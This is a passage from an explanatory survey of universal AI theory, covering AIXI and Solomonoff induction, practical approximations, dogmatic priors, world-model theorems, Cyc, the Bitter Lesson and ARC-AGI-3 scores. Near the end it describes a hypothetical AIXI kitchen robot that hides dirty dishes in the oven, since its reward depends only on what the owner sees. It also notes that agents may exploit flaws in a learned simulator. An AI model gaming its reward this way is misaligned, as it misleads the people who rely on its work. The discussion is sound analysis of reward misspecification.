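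The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. The agent should keep playing scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper for a certain win. This requires planning two steps ahead. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a planner that compared only the first action and assumed random play afterwards, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.20. In an extended version of Tiger, where the agent has to listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door, the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The simpler planner did about as well in the other games, which Veness and colleagues attribute to how little planning those games require.

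MC-AIXI-CTW needed five million steps to learn to play Kuhn poker well, even though the game has only three cards and two actions. This was still a respectable result at the time, as the agent matched or beat two older general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game where Veness and colleagues compared them.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states. The agent could not see the maze. At each step it received 16 bits, which showed where the adjacent walls were, whether a ghost or food was visible in each direction, whether food was nearby, and whether a power pill was active. Its average reward rose with more experience and with more sampled futures. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. But it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors.

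Veness and colleagues were optimistic that more computation would improve the agent's performance, but they identified the main obstacle as CTW's need for a short stretch of recent bits to contain what matters for prediction. A step of Pac-Man takes 26 bits to encode, including the action and reward, so the agent's 96-bit memory covered fewer than four steps. A longer memory would not be enough, because CTW learns separately for every context it distinguishes. Experience in one corridor does not help in another that produces slightly different bits, and every extra bit of context can double the number of cases to learn. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. A single screen of an Atari game, with 33,600 pixels in 128 possible colours, takes 235,200 bits.

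Neural networks do better here because they use the same parameters for similar inputs. In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. After roughly 38 days of playing time per game, it played about as well as a professional games tester across the whole set. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, combined Monte Carlo tree search with a learned neural model, where Veness and colleagues had used CTW. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules in advance, and set new records on Atari games. The comparison with the Pac-Man test is not exact, since an Atari screen shows the whole maze, but a 96-bit context tree could not have learned from such screens even with more computation.

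### Why pretraining might approximate Solomonoff's predictor

The indirect argument starts with a mathematical identity between prediction and compression. If a predictor gives the next item probability *p*, a suitable code can store that item in about −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Anyone with the same predictor can recover the original text exactly. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this method turns any probabilistic predictor into a lossless compressor. Pretraining minimises the total number of bits, so training a language model to predict text better is the same as training it to compress text better.

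In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. It reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a specialised image format. It reduced speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a specialised audio format.

These figures leave out the size of the model, which is about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) note that foundation models compress worse than standard algorithms once their parameters are counted. They trained much smaller networks on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio to find a size that would beat the standard algorithms with parameters included. Networks with millions of parameters did so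 on the kinds of data they had been trained on, but they generally did poorly on other kinds, where large models do better.

The objection matters because Solomonoff's theory measures simplicity by the length of the whole program. But the sender does not have to transmit the parameters if the receiver can repeat the training. The sender can instead transmit a short training program followed by the data, with each part encoded by the network as it stood just before training on that part. The total length then reflects all the network's early mistakes but not its final size. This way of counting also fits the comparison with AIXI better, since AIXI is itself a learning algorithm.

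*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) argues that a network trained on data from many different sources learns to make the same predictions as Bayes' rule. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin with two heads. Out of 200 sequences, all 100 from the two-headed coin start with two heads, as do about 25 of the 100 from the fair coin. The third flip is also heads in all of those 100 and in about half of the 25, which makes 112.5 out of 125, or 90%. A network that minimises its prediction error must therefore learn to predict heads with probability 0.9 after two heads, exactly as Bayes' rule does. Nobody programmed the rule into the network, and its parameters do not change while it reads a new sequence, but its predictions adapt as if it were weighing the two hypotheses.

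A network trained on any mixture of sources that achieves the lowest possible error predicts like a Bayesian whose prior matches each source's share of the training data. If the data were the output of random programs, weighted as in the universal prior, the ideal network would be Solomonoff's predictor.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff's predictor with neural networks. They generated random programs for a simple universal machine, ran them with limits on length and time, and trained several types of network to predict the output. Larger networks predicted better, and what they learned carried over to some other kinds of sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that such data can teach networks universal prediction strategies. But nobody can measure how far the networks remain from Solomonoff's predictor, because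 nobody can calculate its predictions.

Language models learn from human text instead of random programs, so the argument also requires sufficiently varied text and a good enough network. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review that Hutter co-wrote, argues that predicting massive and diverse data amounts to compression and approximate Bayesian inference. *Understanding is Compression* (2024) goes further, claiming that large models make it possible to "bypass" Solomonoff's incomputable prior. This claim assumes that the network's predictions converge to the best possible ones, and that assumption needs proof.

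One possible reason a network would prefer simple explanations, as Solomonoff's prior does, is that engineers often add a penalty for large parameters during training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that such a penalty leads to asymptotically optimal compression. The proof assumes that training finds the best of all possible networks and that the penalty has the right strength for the complexity of the task. It applies only in the limit of infinitely complex tasks. Actual training is not guaranteed to find the best network, so the result makes a preference for simplicity plausible but does not establish how strong it is in practice.

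### A small average error can hide large ones

Li and Teng examined what happens when the network is only approximately as good as the ideal predictor. Suppose that its expected total error over a whole sequence of bits exceeds the minimum by only 0.01 bits. If a source's output begins in a way that has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, in the training data, the network could then guess at random for more than 10,000 steps in a row. Each random guess adds at most one bit of error, and the situation is so rare that the average rises by no more than 0.01 bits.

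The total error of Solomonoff's predictor grows only in proportion to the source's complexity. Li and Teng prove that an approximate predictor's possible extra error doubles with each additional bit of complexity, and that no better general guarantee exists. When sources are weighted by how often they appear in training, however, the average extra squared error is at most about 0.7 times the excess loss. A network can therefore nearly match the universal predictor on average and still fail completely on particular tasks.

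The choice of universal machine also matters more for approximate predictors than for exact ones. For an exact predictor, switching machines adds at most the length of an interpreter to the complexity of each source. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's guarantee for the new machine's mixture of sources multiplies the excess loss by up to 4^*c*, where *c* is the interpreter's length in bits, so even a 10-bit interpreter can give a factor of about a million.

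These are worst cases. The proof shows that some predictor with a tiny average error fails this badly, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Li and Teng think it may help explain why language models get high average scores on benchmarks but do poorly on some rare tasks. They also recommend giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the data, the average excess loss can be multiplied by up to about 1/λ on those tasks. Raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred lowers that factor from a million to a hundred. This supports adding synthetic data or fine-tuning for such tasks, both of which developers already did. The result is new, and Li and Teng report that they drafted all the proofs with AI tools and then checked them.

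I think the indirect argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its strongest advocates want. Pretraining pushes a network towards the Bayesian predictor for its own training data, but a low average error does not give the network the broad guarantee that makes Solomonoff's predictor universal.

### Universal agents that do not plan

A predictor covers only half of AIXI, since an agent also has to choose actions. In 2023, Elliot Catt and others, including Hutter, proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces planning with more prediction. The agent learns a model of its environment and a model of its own behaviour. For each available action, it estimates how much reward it would collect if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will. It picks the action with the highest estimate, without searching for the best sequence of later actions.

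The two-lever example from the first section shows how this can work and how it can fail. Suppose the agent has two pulls left. If it expects to pull A second whatever happens, trying B first is worth about 0.88, less than the 1 it gets from pulling A twice, so it pulls A. If it expects to stay with B after a payment and return to A otherwise, trying B first is worth 1.08, so it makes the better choice and tries B. But an agent that never tries B cannot find out how it would behave after B paid.

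*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. Kim and Lee repair the proof by having the agent occasionally take a random action. They then prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually stays within a small margin ε of the best possible, where ε depends on how often it takes random actions.

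Kim and Lee also propose AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. It records each action and the total reward over the next *H* steps, and uses a Bayesian predictor to estimate this total for each action it could take now. It takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random ones. The agent doesn't know the total for a recent action until *H* steps later, so Kim and Lee use *N* separate predictors that take turns, each working from a record that includes the totals only at intervals of *N* steps. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a margin of 0.1, their theorem allows a random action once every 2,000 steps, a horizon of 149 steps and 226 predictors.

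Those numbers look manageable, but the theorem also requires each predictor's set of hypotheses to include the true one about the rewards AIQI will collect. Those rewards depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the predictors. The known way to meet this condition for a broad class of environments uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. No ordinary computer can implement one exactly.

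The guarantee also puts no limit on how long learning takes, and it compares the agent only with the best that is still possible from its current situation. In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, an agent that has gone to hell counts as optimal because nothing it does can earn any reward. AIQI never stops exploring, so it will eventually take a fatal action if one is always available. AIXI stops exploring when it no longer expects a benefit, which is why it doesn't meet the standard that AIQI meets. But AIXI still has the higher average reward under its prior, so neither agent is simply better.

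AIQI and AIXI also differ in how they learn from someone else's experience. Suppose AIQI studies the games of beginners who often choose a strong opening and then blunder. It learns that the opening usually leads to a loss, and avoids it. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail permanently in this kind of situation, even where AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same record.

Kim and Lee built a version of AIQI with CTW as the predictor and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a 4 × 4 grid. AIQI did better for the same computing time because it does not have to sample futures. To keep the running time manageable, they had limited MC-AIXI-CTW's search in the grid game to 40 futures, and they note that it can play optimally with far more computation. I find the choice of games more telling, because sixteen years after MC-AIXI-CTW, agents derived directly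 from AIXI were still competing at three-card poker, while language models with no such derivation were doing professional programming work.

### Did the theory guide practice?

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues say that universal AI has arguably not been the main driver of modern progress. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building a modern combustion engine. Their assessment carries some weight because the co-authors include Hutter and Legg, who have more reason than most to credit the theory.

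In two cases, engineers were already using a method before theorists explained it. Researchers had used model-free reinforcement learning since at least 1989, when Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, but the first proof that a model-free agent can be optimal in general environments came in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, four years before Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs.

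However, the theory did point some people towards general learning agents and text prediction early on. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on universal AI under Hutter before he co-founded DeepMind, and he, Veness and David Silver, another author of the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, all worked on DQN. In 2006, Hutter launched a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, on the grounds that better compression requires more intelligence. But the designs of DQN and the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can be explained without AIXI. DQN's design came from Q-learning and image-recognition networks, and the transformer came from work on machine translation.

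The best argument for the theory is that it defines a standard. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to principles in decision theory and statistics that specify the best choice when computation is unlimited and help researchers design practical methods. In a related argument, Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard wrote in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that such models let researchers study how very capable agents would behave before anyone can build them. Such study is useful even if the eventual systems have a completely different design, as long as the behaviour comes from pursuing a goal well rather than from the details of AIXI.

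The theory also separates prediction, planning and exploration, which makes it easier to say what a system lacks. Genewein and colleagues observe that AIXI would be a reason to add explicit planning and decision-making to a strong predictor, but they leave open how far current agent software does this, or how far networks learn to do it through reinforcement learning. They list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models. They think the theory gives non-trivial, though incomplete and inconclusive, reasons to believe the present approach could go very far.

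AIXI is less useful as a bound than the comparison with thermodynamics suggests. An engineer can calculate that a heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can be at most 50% efficient, measure that a particular engine reaches 35%, and see how much room for improvement is left. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score on a broad set of tasks, so nobody can calculate how far an AI system falls short of it.

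## How much of the work lies in the model of the world?

AIXI starts with the universal prior and learns everything else from experience. Engineers may still need to supply part of the model of the world, because the prior depends on which universal machine they choose. A bad choice causes a limited number of extra errors for Solomonoff's predictor, which observes without acting, but it can do permanent damage when an agent acts.

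### A prior that experience cannot correct

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage a bad prior can do. For any computable policy (a rule that determines what to do after each possible history), they construct a universal machine that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount ε. They call the resulting prior a dogmatic prior.

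The construction adds one hypothesis to the ordinary universal prior. In this hypothetical world, everything happens as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell" and gets a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives this world a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary weights by ε/2.

Suppose the agent has to predict a sequence of bits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. The policy gets only every third bit right, so it earns an average of 1/3. If ε is 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the world with the hell in it. If the agent follows the policy, it expects about 1/3 per step in either case. If it deviates, it has a 100/101 chance of earning nothing. Even if it would get a perfect score under the ordinary hypotheses, deviating is worth at most 1/101 per step, slightly less than 0.01. The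 agent therefore follows the policy, although it would earn an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin.

More experience does not help, because both hypotheses predict the same observations while the agent obeys. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds at 100 to 1 even after a million steps. The agent could discover that there is no hell only by disobeying, which it never does. It correctly learns what its own policy earns, but not what other policies would have earned.

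The machine that defines this prior can be close to an ordinary one. With ε at 0.01, it can run any ordinary program with seven extra bits. Those bits raise the limit on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor by about 2.4 over an endless sequence, but they can make AIXI lose two thirds of the available reward at every step.

The threat works only while the policy's expected reward stays above ε, since an agent with almost nothing to lose will take the risk. It also works only on agents that look ahead. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a horizon of one step does learn to predict sequences, because no later punishment can deter it.

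One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. The agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior. However, it must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Like AIQI, it can also meet its standard while stuck in a trap.

Dogmatic priors also undermine the Legg-Hutter score. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and an AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy meets Hutter's minimum requirement that no other agent do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

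Choosing a machine would be easier if some were more natural than others. Markus Müller tried to find the natural ones in 2010 by working out how easily machines simulate one another, but proved that his method cannot identify any. Requiring a short translation to and from a reference machine still leaves someone to choose that reference machine. People reject the dogmatic prior because they have seen that the world does not punish every deviation from an arbitrary rule, so the universal prior does not remove the need for knowledge about the world. Either the designer chooses a prior that suits the agent's surroundings, or the agent needs enough safe experience to overcome a bad one.

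### How complex must a general predictor be?

Solomonoff's predictor can learn any computable sequence, but no program can implement it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no simple program can be almost as general, even with unlimited data and computing time.

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats any given predictor. Take a predictor that predicts 0 for the first bit and then predicts that each bit will repeat the one before. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on makes every prediction wrong. A programmer could add a rule for alternating bits, but some other sequence would then defeat the improved version. A program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and flipping its answers, so it is only a few bits longer than the predictor.

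If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on each one, its own complexity must be at least about *n* bits. If it were much simpler, there would be a sequence within that limit that it could not learn.

Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly this size exists. It has to contain the number of programs of up to *n* bits that keep producing output forever. The predictor runs all the programs until that many have produced enough output, then copies one whose output matches the data so far. For *n* = 1,000, the number takes about 1,021 bits to store, or 128 characters. But nobody has a general method for calculating it, because of the halting problem.

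Above some level of complexity, which Legg puts on the order of 1,000 bits, a consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Both results extend to reinforcement learning agents, since these agents have to predict their rewards.

The theorem does not imply that a general AI must be an enormous program. Some very complex sequences are easy to learn, such as a long random string that repeats forever. Legg also proves that a single small program can learn any sequence whose *n*th bit, once *n* is large, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. The program does this by running more and more other programs for longer and longer. By the hundredth bit, the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, so no real computer could generate the sequences that require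 a complex predictor.

That small program is useless in practice because it takes exponential time. Legg points out that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, and this version matters more to an engineer. It means that a fast predictor cannot learn every sequence that is about as fast to generate. A small, fast learner is still possible if it specialises in the kinds of patterns found in the world, but someone or something has to build in that specialisation.

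A learning program can also be much smaller than what it learns. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, which can hold at most 750 megabytes of information, and only part of this concerns the brain. This limits how much a person can inherit through DNA, though a newborn also depends on cells and care that DNA does not describe. The code that trains a large language model is tiny compared with the model's parameters, and most of the information in the model comes from the data.

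### Writing the knowledge down by hand

The most ambitious attempt to supply the knowledge directly was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat thought AI programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. His staff therefore wrote down everyday knowledge in formal logic, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, for example that dead people stay dead. He hoped Cyc would know enough by the mid-1990s to learn the rest by reading.

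In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the actual effort at about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, for some 30 million assertions. That is almost six times the labour Lenat estimated and 120 times the number of assertions. By these figures, each person-year yielded about 20 times as many assertions as he had expected, so the project overran because he had underestimated how much there was to write.

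The assertions also interacted in unexpected ways. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) retells an anecdote in which Cyc processed a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, and it treated the razor as a part of "Fred while shaving". It therefore asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. A programmer can correct a mistake like this, but someone has to find each one first.

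Cyc did become a usable product. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to help researchers find suitable patients for medical studies. But it could never acquire most of its knowledge without people, and it did not become a general AI. Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models could still benefit from Cyc's explicit reasoning, because people can check each step behind its conclusions. This is a reasonable argument for combining the two methods, but a weak one for writing the world model by hand, since language models now handle stories like Fred's without hand-written rules.

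### Letting a machine find it

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that Cyc's difficulties were part of a pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then slows, and eventually a more general method that can use much more computation overtakes the program. Sutton recommends two such methods, search and learning.

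Sutton's examples include computer chess, where many researchers had tried to capture how strong players think. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from recordings outperformed programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so people should build in only the methods for discovering them.

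The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity was still needed, but in different places. His main example was the convolutional network, which had transformed image recognition. Its designers built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image, so the network does not have to learn to recognize a cat separately in each part of the image. People also selected and labelled the training images.

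Engineers still make many such choices, including which data to collect or filter out, how information can flow through the network, and what tasks the system practises during reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues give figures that suggest how much these choices matter. Each year, better hardware has increased computation per dollar about 1.5-fold, spending has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these make "effective" computation grow about elevenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute about 45% of that growth, mostly through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

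These figures are uncertain, and they do not refute Sutton, because most of the improvements make learning more efficient in general rather than adding facts about the world. But they contradict a cruder reading of his essay, that researchers can just wait for faster computers. Engineers no longer write the world model themselves, but they do a great deal of work on the process that produces it.

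### What a capable agent must have learned

Whether training produces a world model depends partly on what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators, models of how a system changes over time, and models that predict both observations and actions. The clearest theoretical result uses a narrow definition, in which a world model gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action.

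*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with this kind of general ability must have learned a model of the world, even if its designers never gave it one. The paper contrasts this with Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. For example, a robot might face a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. An examiner who does not know this figure tells the robot to push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm first and the door then opens at most *k* times, or if it raises its right arm first and the door then opens more than *k* times. The robot cannot change the door's chance of opening, so a competent robot raises the arm that corresponds to the more likely result.

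If *k* is 6, the robot should raise its right arm, because the chance of more than six openings is 65%. If *k* is 7, it should raise its left arm, because the chance of at most seven openings is 62%. The examiner sees the robot switch arms and estimates that the door opens about 7 times in 10. By repeating this for every state and action, the examiner can reconstruct the whole environment from the robot's choices. The robot could not choose well without information about how the door behaves.

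For a transition with true probability *P*, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

$$
\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}
$$

where *n* is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ limits how far its success rate falls below the best possible. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal agent would. For such an agent, the formula gives these limits:

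| Subgoals in a row | Largest error for a 50% event | Largest error for a 1% event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 4.7 points |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

An agent that handles long sequences of subgoals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. With 1,001 subgoals and a success rate only a tenth of the best possible, the model's estimate of a 50% probability is still off by at most about 7 percentage points. But with 101 subgoals, the possible error for a rare event with a 1% probability is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

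The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of a finite environment with fixed rules, and that it can get from any state to any other. There must be at least two actions, and the agent must not choose between them at random. It also has to perform well on every goal the proof uses, although these goals can be few and simple. This last assumption is demanding because real systems often do well on some goals and fail completely on others.

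Richens and colleagues tested that case by training agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even so, the average error of the reconstructed model was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. Twenty states is very few, however, and nobody has reconstructed the model of a large language model agent in this way.

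*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by covering agents that act partly at random and do not see the complete state. For random agents, the proof requires a success rate of more than half the best possible, and the reconstructed model is less accurate.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the door example, "at most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of results, but he needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences. Suppose, for example, that a robot would rather bet on three openings in a row than on a single failure, but would rather bet on a single failure than on four openings in a row. If both preferences are right, the door must open between 68% and 72% of the time.

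An agent that optimizes only for the next step does not need a world model. A gambler who always picks the better of two slot machines makes the same choice whether the machines pay out 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices. This matches the importance of the horizon in AIXI, since planning several steps ahead requires weighing probabilities against each other.

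The theorem also does not show that an agent consults its model or plans with it. The information may exist only in the pattern of the agent's choices. AIQI, the previous section's agent with no explicit model, is therefore compatible with the result, and in any case it pursues a single reward instead of many different goals.

If the theorem applies to the real world, building an agent that can carry out long and varied tasks there is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the relevant part of the world. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion and add that it may be much harder. Where data are scarce or events are unpredictable, the agent has to learn as it goes, and its learning is limited by the pace of events rather than the speed of its processor.

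### Predicting orbits without learning about gravity

A system can also make excellent predictions without learning the mechanism that produces the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets. It predicted future positions accurately, even in data it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formula that best described the transformer's answers made no physical sense, and it differed from one part of the data to another.

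They conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of a compact theory. A shortage of training data alone does not seem to explain the failure, since the data contained as many as 20 billion tokens, the units such models divide data into.

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton found the law of force that explains those ellipses and also covers tides, comets and spacecraft. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this contrast to examine why the transformer learned no forces, and what role is played by inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning system prefer some explanations to others. One possible bias is a limit on how much of the past the network is given. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve to it and extend the curve. With only the last few positions,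 it has to work out how the planet's velocity is changing, which depends on the force. If such choices determine what a network learns, engineers who design its architecture are also shaping its world model.

This finding does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Their definition requires correct predictions of the next state, which the transformer made for familiar kinds of orbit. Predicting where Mars will be next month doesn't require Newton's laws. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment, including knowledge of what causes what. An agent whose model is adequate for every goal in its usual environment can therefore still fail when that environment changes.

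Vafa and colleagues studied a transformer trained only on orbits. Their experiment shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a network has found the underlying mechanism. It doesn't show that today's systems lack the concept of gravity, because a large language model has also been trained on physics textbooks, and can state Newton's law and write a program that applies it. The finding matters most in fields where no textbook exists yet.

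### Practising inside a learned simulator

If a world model is good enough, an agent can practise inside it, which is cheaper and safer than practising in the world. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and others at Google DeepMind did this with an agent called Dreamer 4 in the video game *Minecraft*. They first trained a neural network on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, until it could generate the next video frame in response to mouse movements and key presses. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning inside this simulated game and did not play the real one until its final test.

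The hardest goal in the test was to find a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 successive actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of its attempts and made an iron pickaxe, an intermediate step, in 29%. It was the first agent to reach a diamond without practice in the real game. The low success rate is partly to be expected with an imperfect simulator, since small errors add up over thousands of steps. The simulator had only a short memory and sometimes got the player's inventory wrong.

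Genewein and colleagues suggest that data from simulated and real interaction could sustain progress if developers run out of high-quality data. A learned simulator can generate extra experience for an agent, which reduces its need for real experience. But the simulator cannot supply facts that were missing from its own training data, and an agent that trains only inside it may learn to exploit its mistakes, so the agent still needs some real experience.

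No model of the real world will ever be complete, either. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent always has less capacity than the world that contains it, so it should keep revising its model. The paper proposes measuring how well an agent does this by how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors. In an artificial task built around this measure, simpler linear networks did better as they grew larger, but deep nonlinear networks, the type that nearly all AI systems use, struggled to keep learning. The task is far from practical applications, but it suggests that keeping a model up to date is a separate problem from training it once.

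### Building a model without instructions

Most tests of AI systems let them rely on knowledge from training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is designed to measure how well a system builds a model of something new. It consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. The games avoid language and cultural knowledge, so they depend mainly on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and movement. Later levels of a game combine the rules from earlier ones.

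People can solve all the games, and a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. Trying everything at random therefore earns very little. A system scores about 1% for a level on which it takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline. A low score can mean that the system failed or that it succeeded very inefficiently.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives 0.50% as the best score of a leading model at the release, by Claude Opus 4.6. The later results come from the foundation's pages *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026):

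| Model | Date | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra are from the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game state to the model and returns the model's actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the foundation uses its score to compare models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the information available to the model when it chooses an action.

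In a long game, a system that forgets an earlier discovery, such as that a red tile opens a door, has to make it again, and every repeated experiment lowers the score. The 37-point gap suggests that GPT-6 Astra's main problem under the Standard harness was the lack of a good way to keep and use what it had found, rather than an inability to work out the rules. It is hard to be more precise without knowing which of the features made the difference, or whether OpenAI adjusted them with such games in mind.

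The harness counts as part of the system when we ask how much work remains. AIXI is defined as having a perfect record of everything that has happened, and it can use the whole record at every step. A working agent needs an engineered substitute for that record. The results show that ordinary software can supply much of this substitute, at least for games of this length, but the same model is a less capable agent without that software.

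The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, under the like-for-like harness, counts against the claim that current methods cannot build a model of an unfamiliar environment. However, GPT-6 Astra, like a human player, started with a prior about objects, obstacles and goals, which it got from pretraining and reinforcement learning. MC-AIXI-CTW, which had no such prior, needed millions of steps even for three-card poker. The difference gives some idea of how much a good prior helps.

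The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general AI, and the games leave out much of what makes the real world hard to model. Their rules are few and fixed, each action has a quick result, and the player can start again after a mistake. A company that wants to know whether a new drug is safe, or how competitors will react to a lower price, may wait months or years for the answer and get only one attempt.

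## How much of the work lies in the goal?

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to find out what counts as winning, but the games' designers have already decided that and written software that recognises a win. AIXI likewise takes the reward as given, so the theory begins after someone has stated the goal.

### Where AIXI's reward comes from

AIXI learns what earns reward the same way it learns everything else, so nobody has to explain the goal to it in words. Suppose AIXI controls a kitchen robot whose owner presses a reward button whenever the kitchen looks tidy. "Reward when the floor is dry" and "reward when no dirty dishes are in sight" are rival hypotheses, and AIXI drops any that fail to match the button presses. Hutter wanted this flexibility because designers rarely know the utility function or the environment in advance.

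The owner still has to press the button at the right times. Hutter explains that the reward comes from outside because people will eventually be the environment the agent deals with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But any mistake in the rewards becomes part of what the agent learns. If the robot hides the dirty dishes in the oven and the owner presses the button without looking there, the reward depends on whether any dirty dishes are in sight rather than on whether all the dishes are clean. AIXI would correctly conclude that hiding dishes brings as much reward as washing them.

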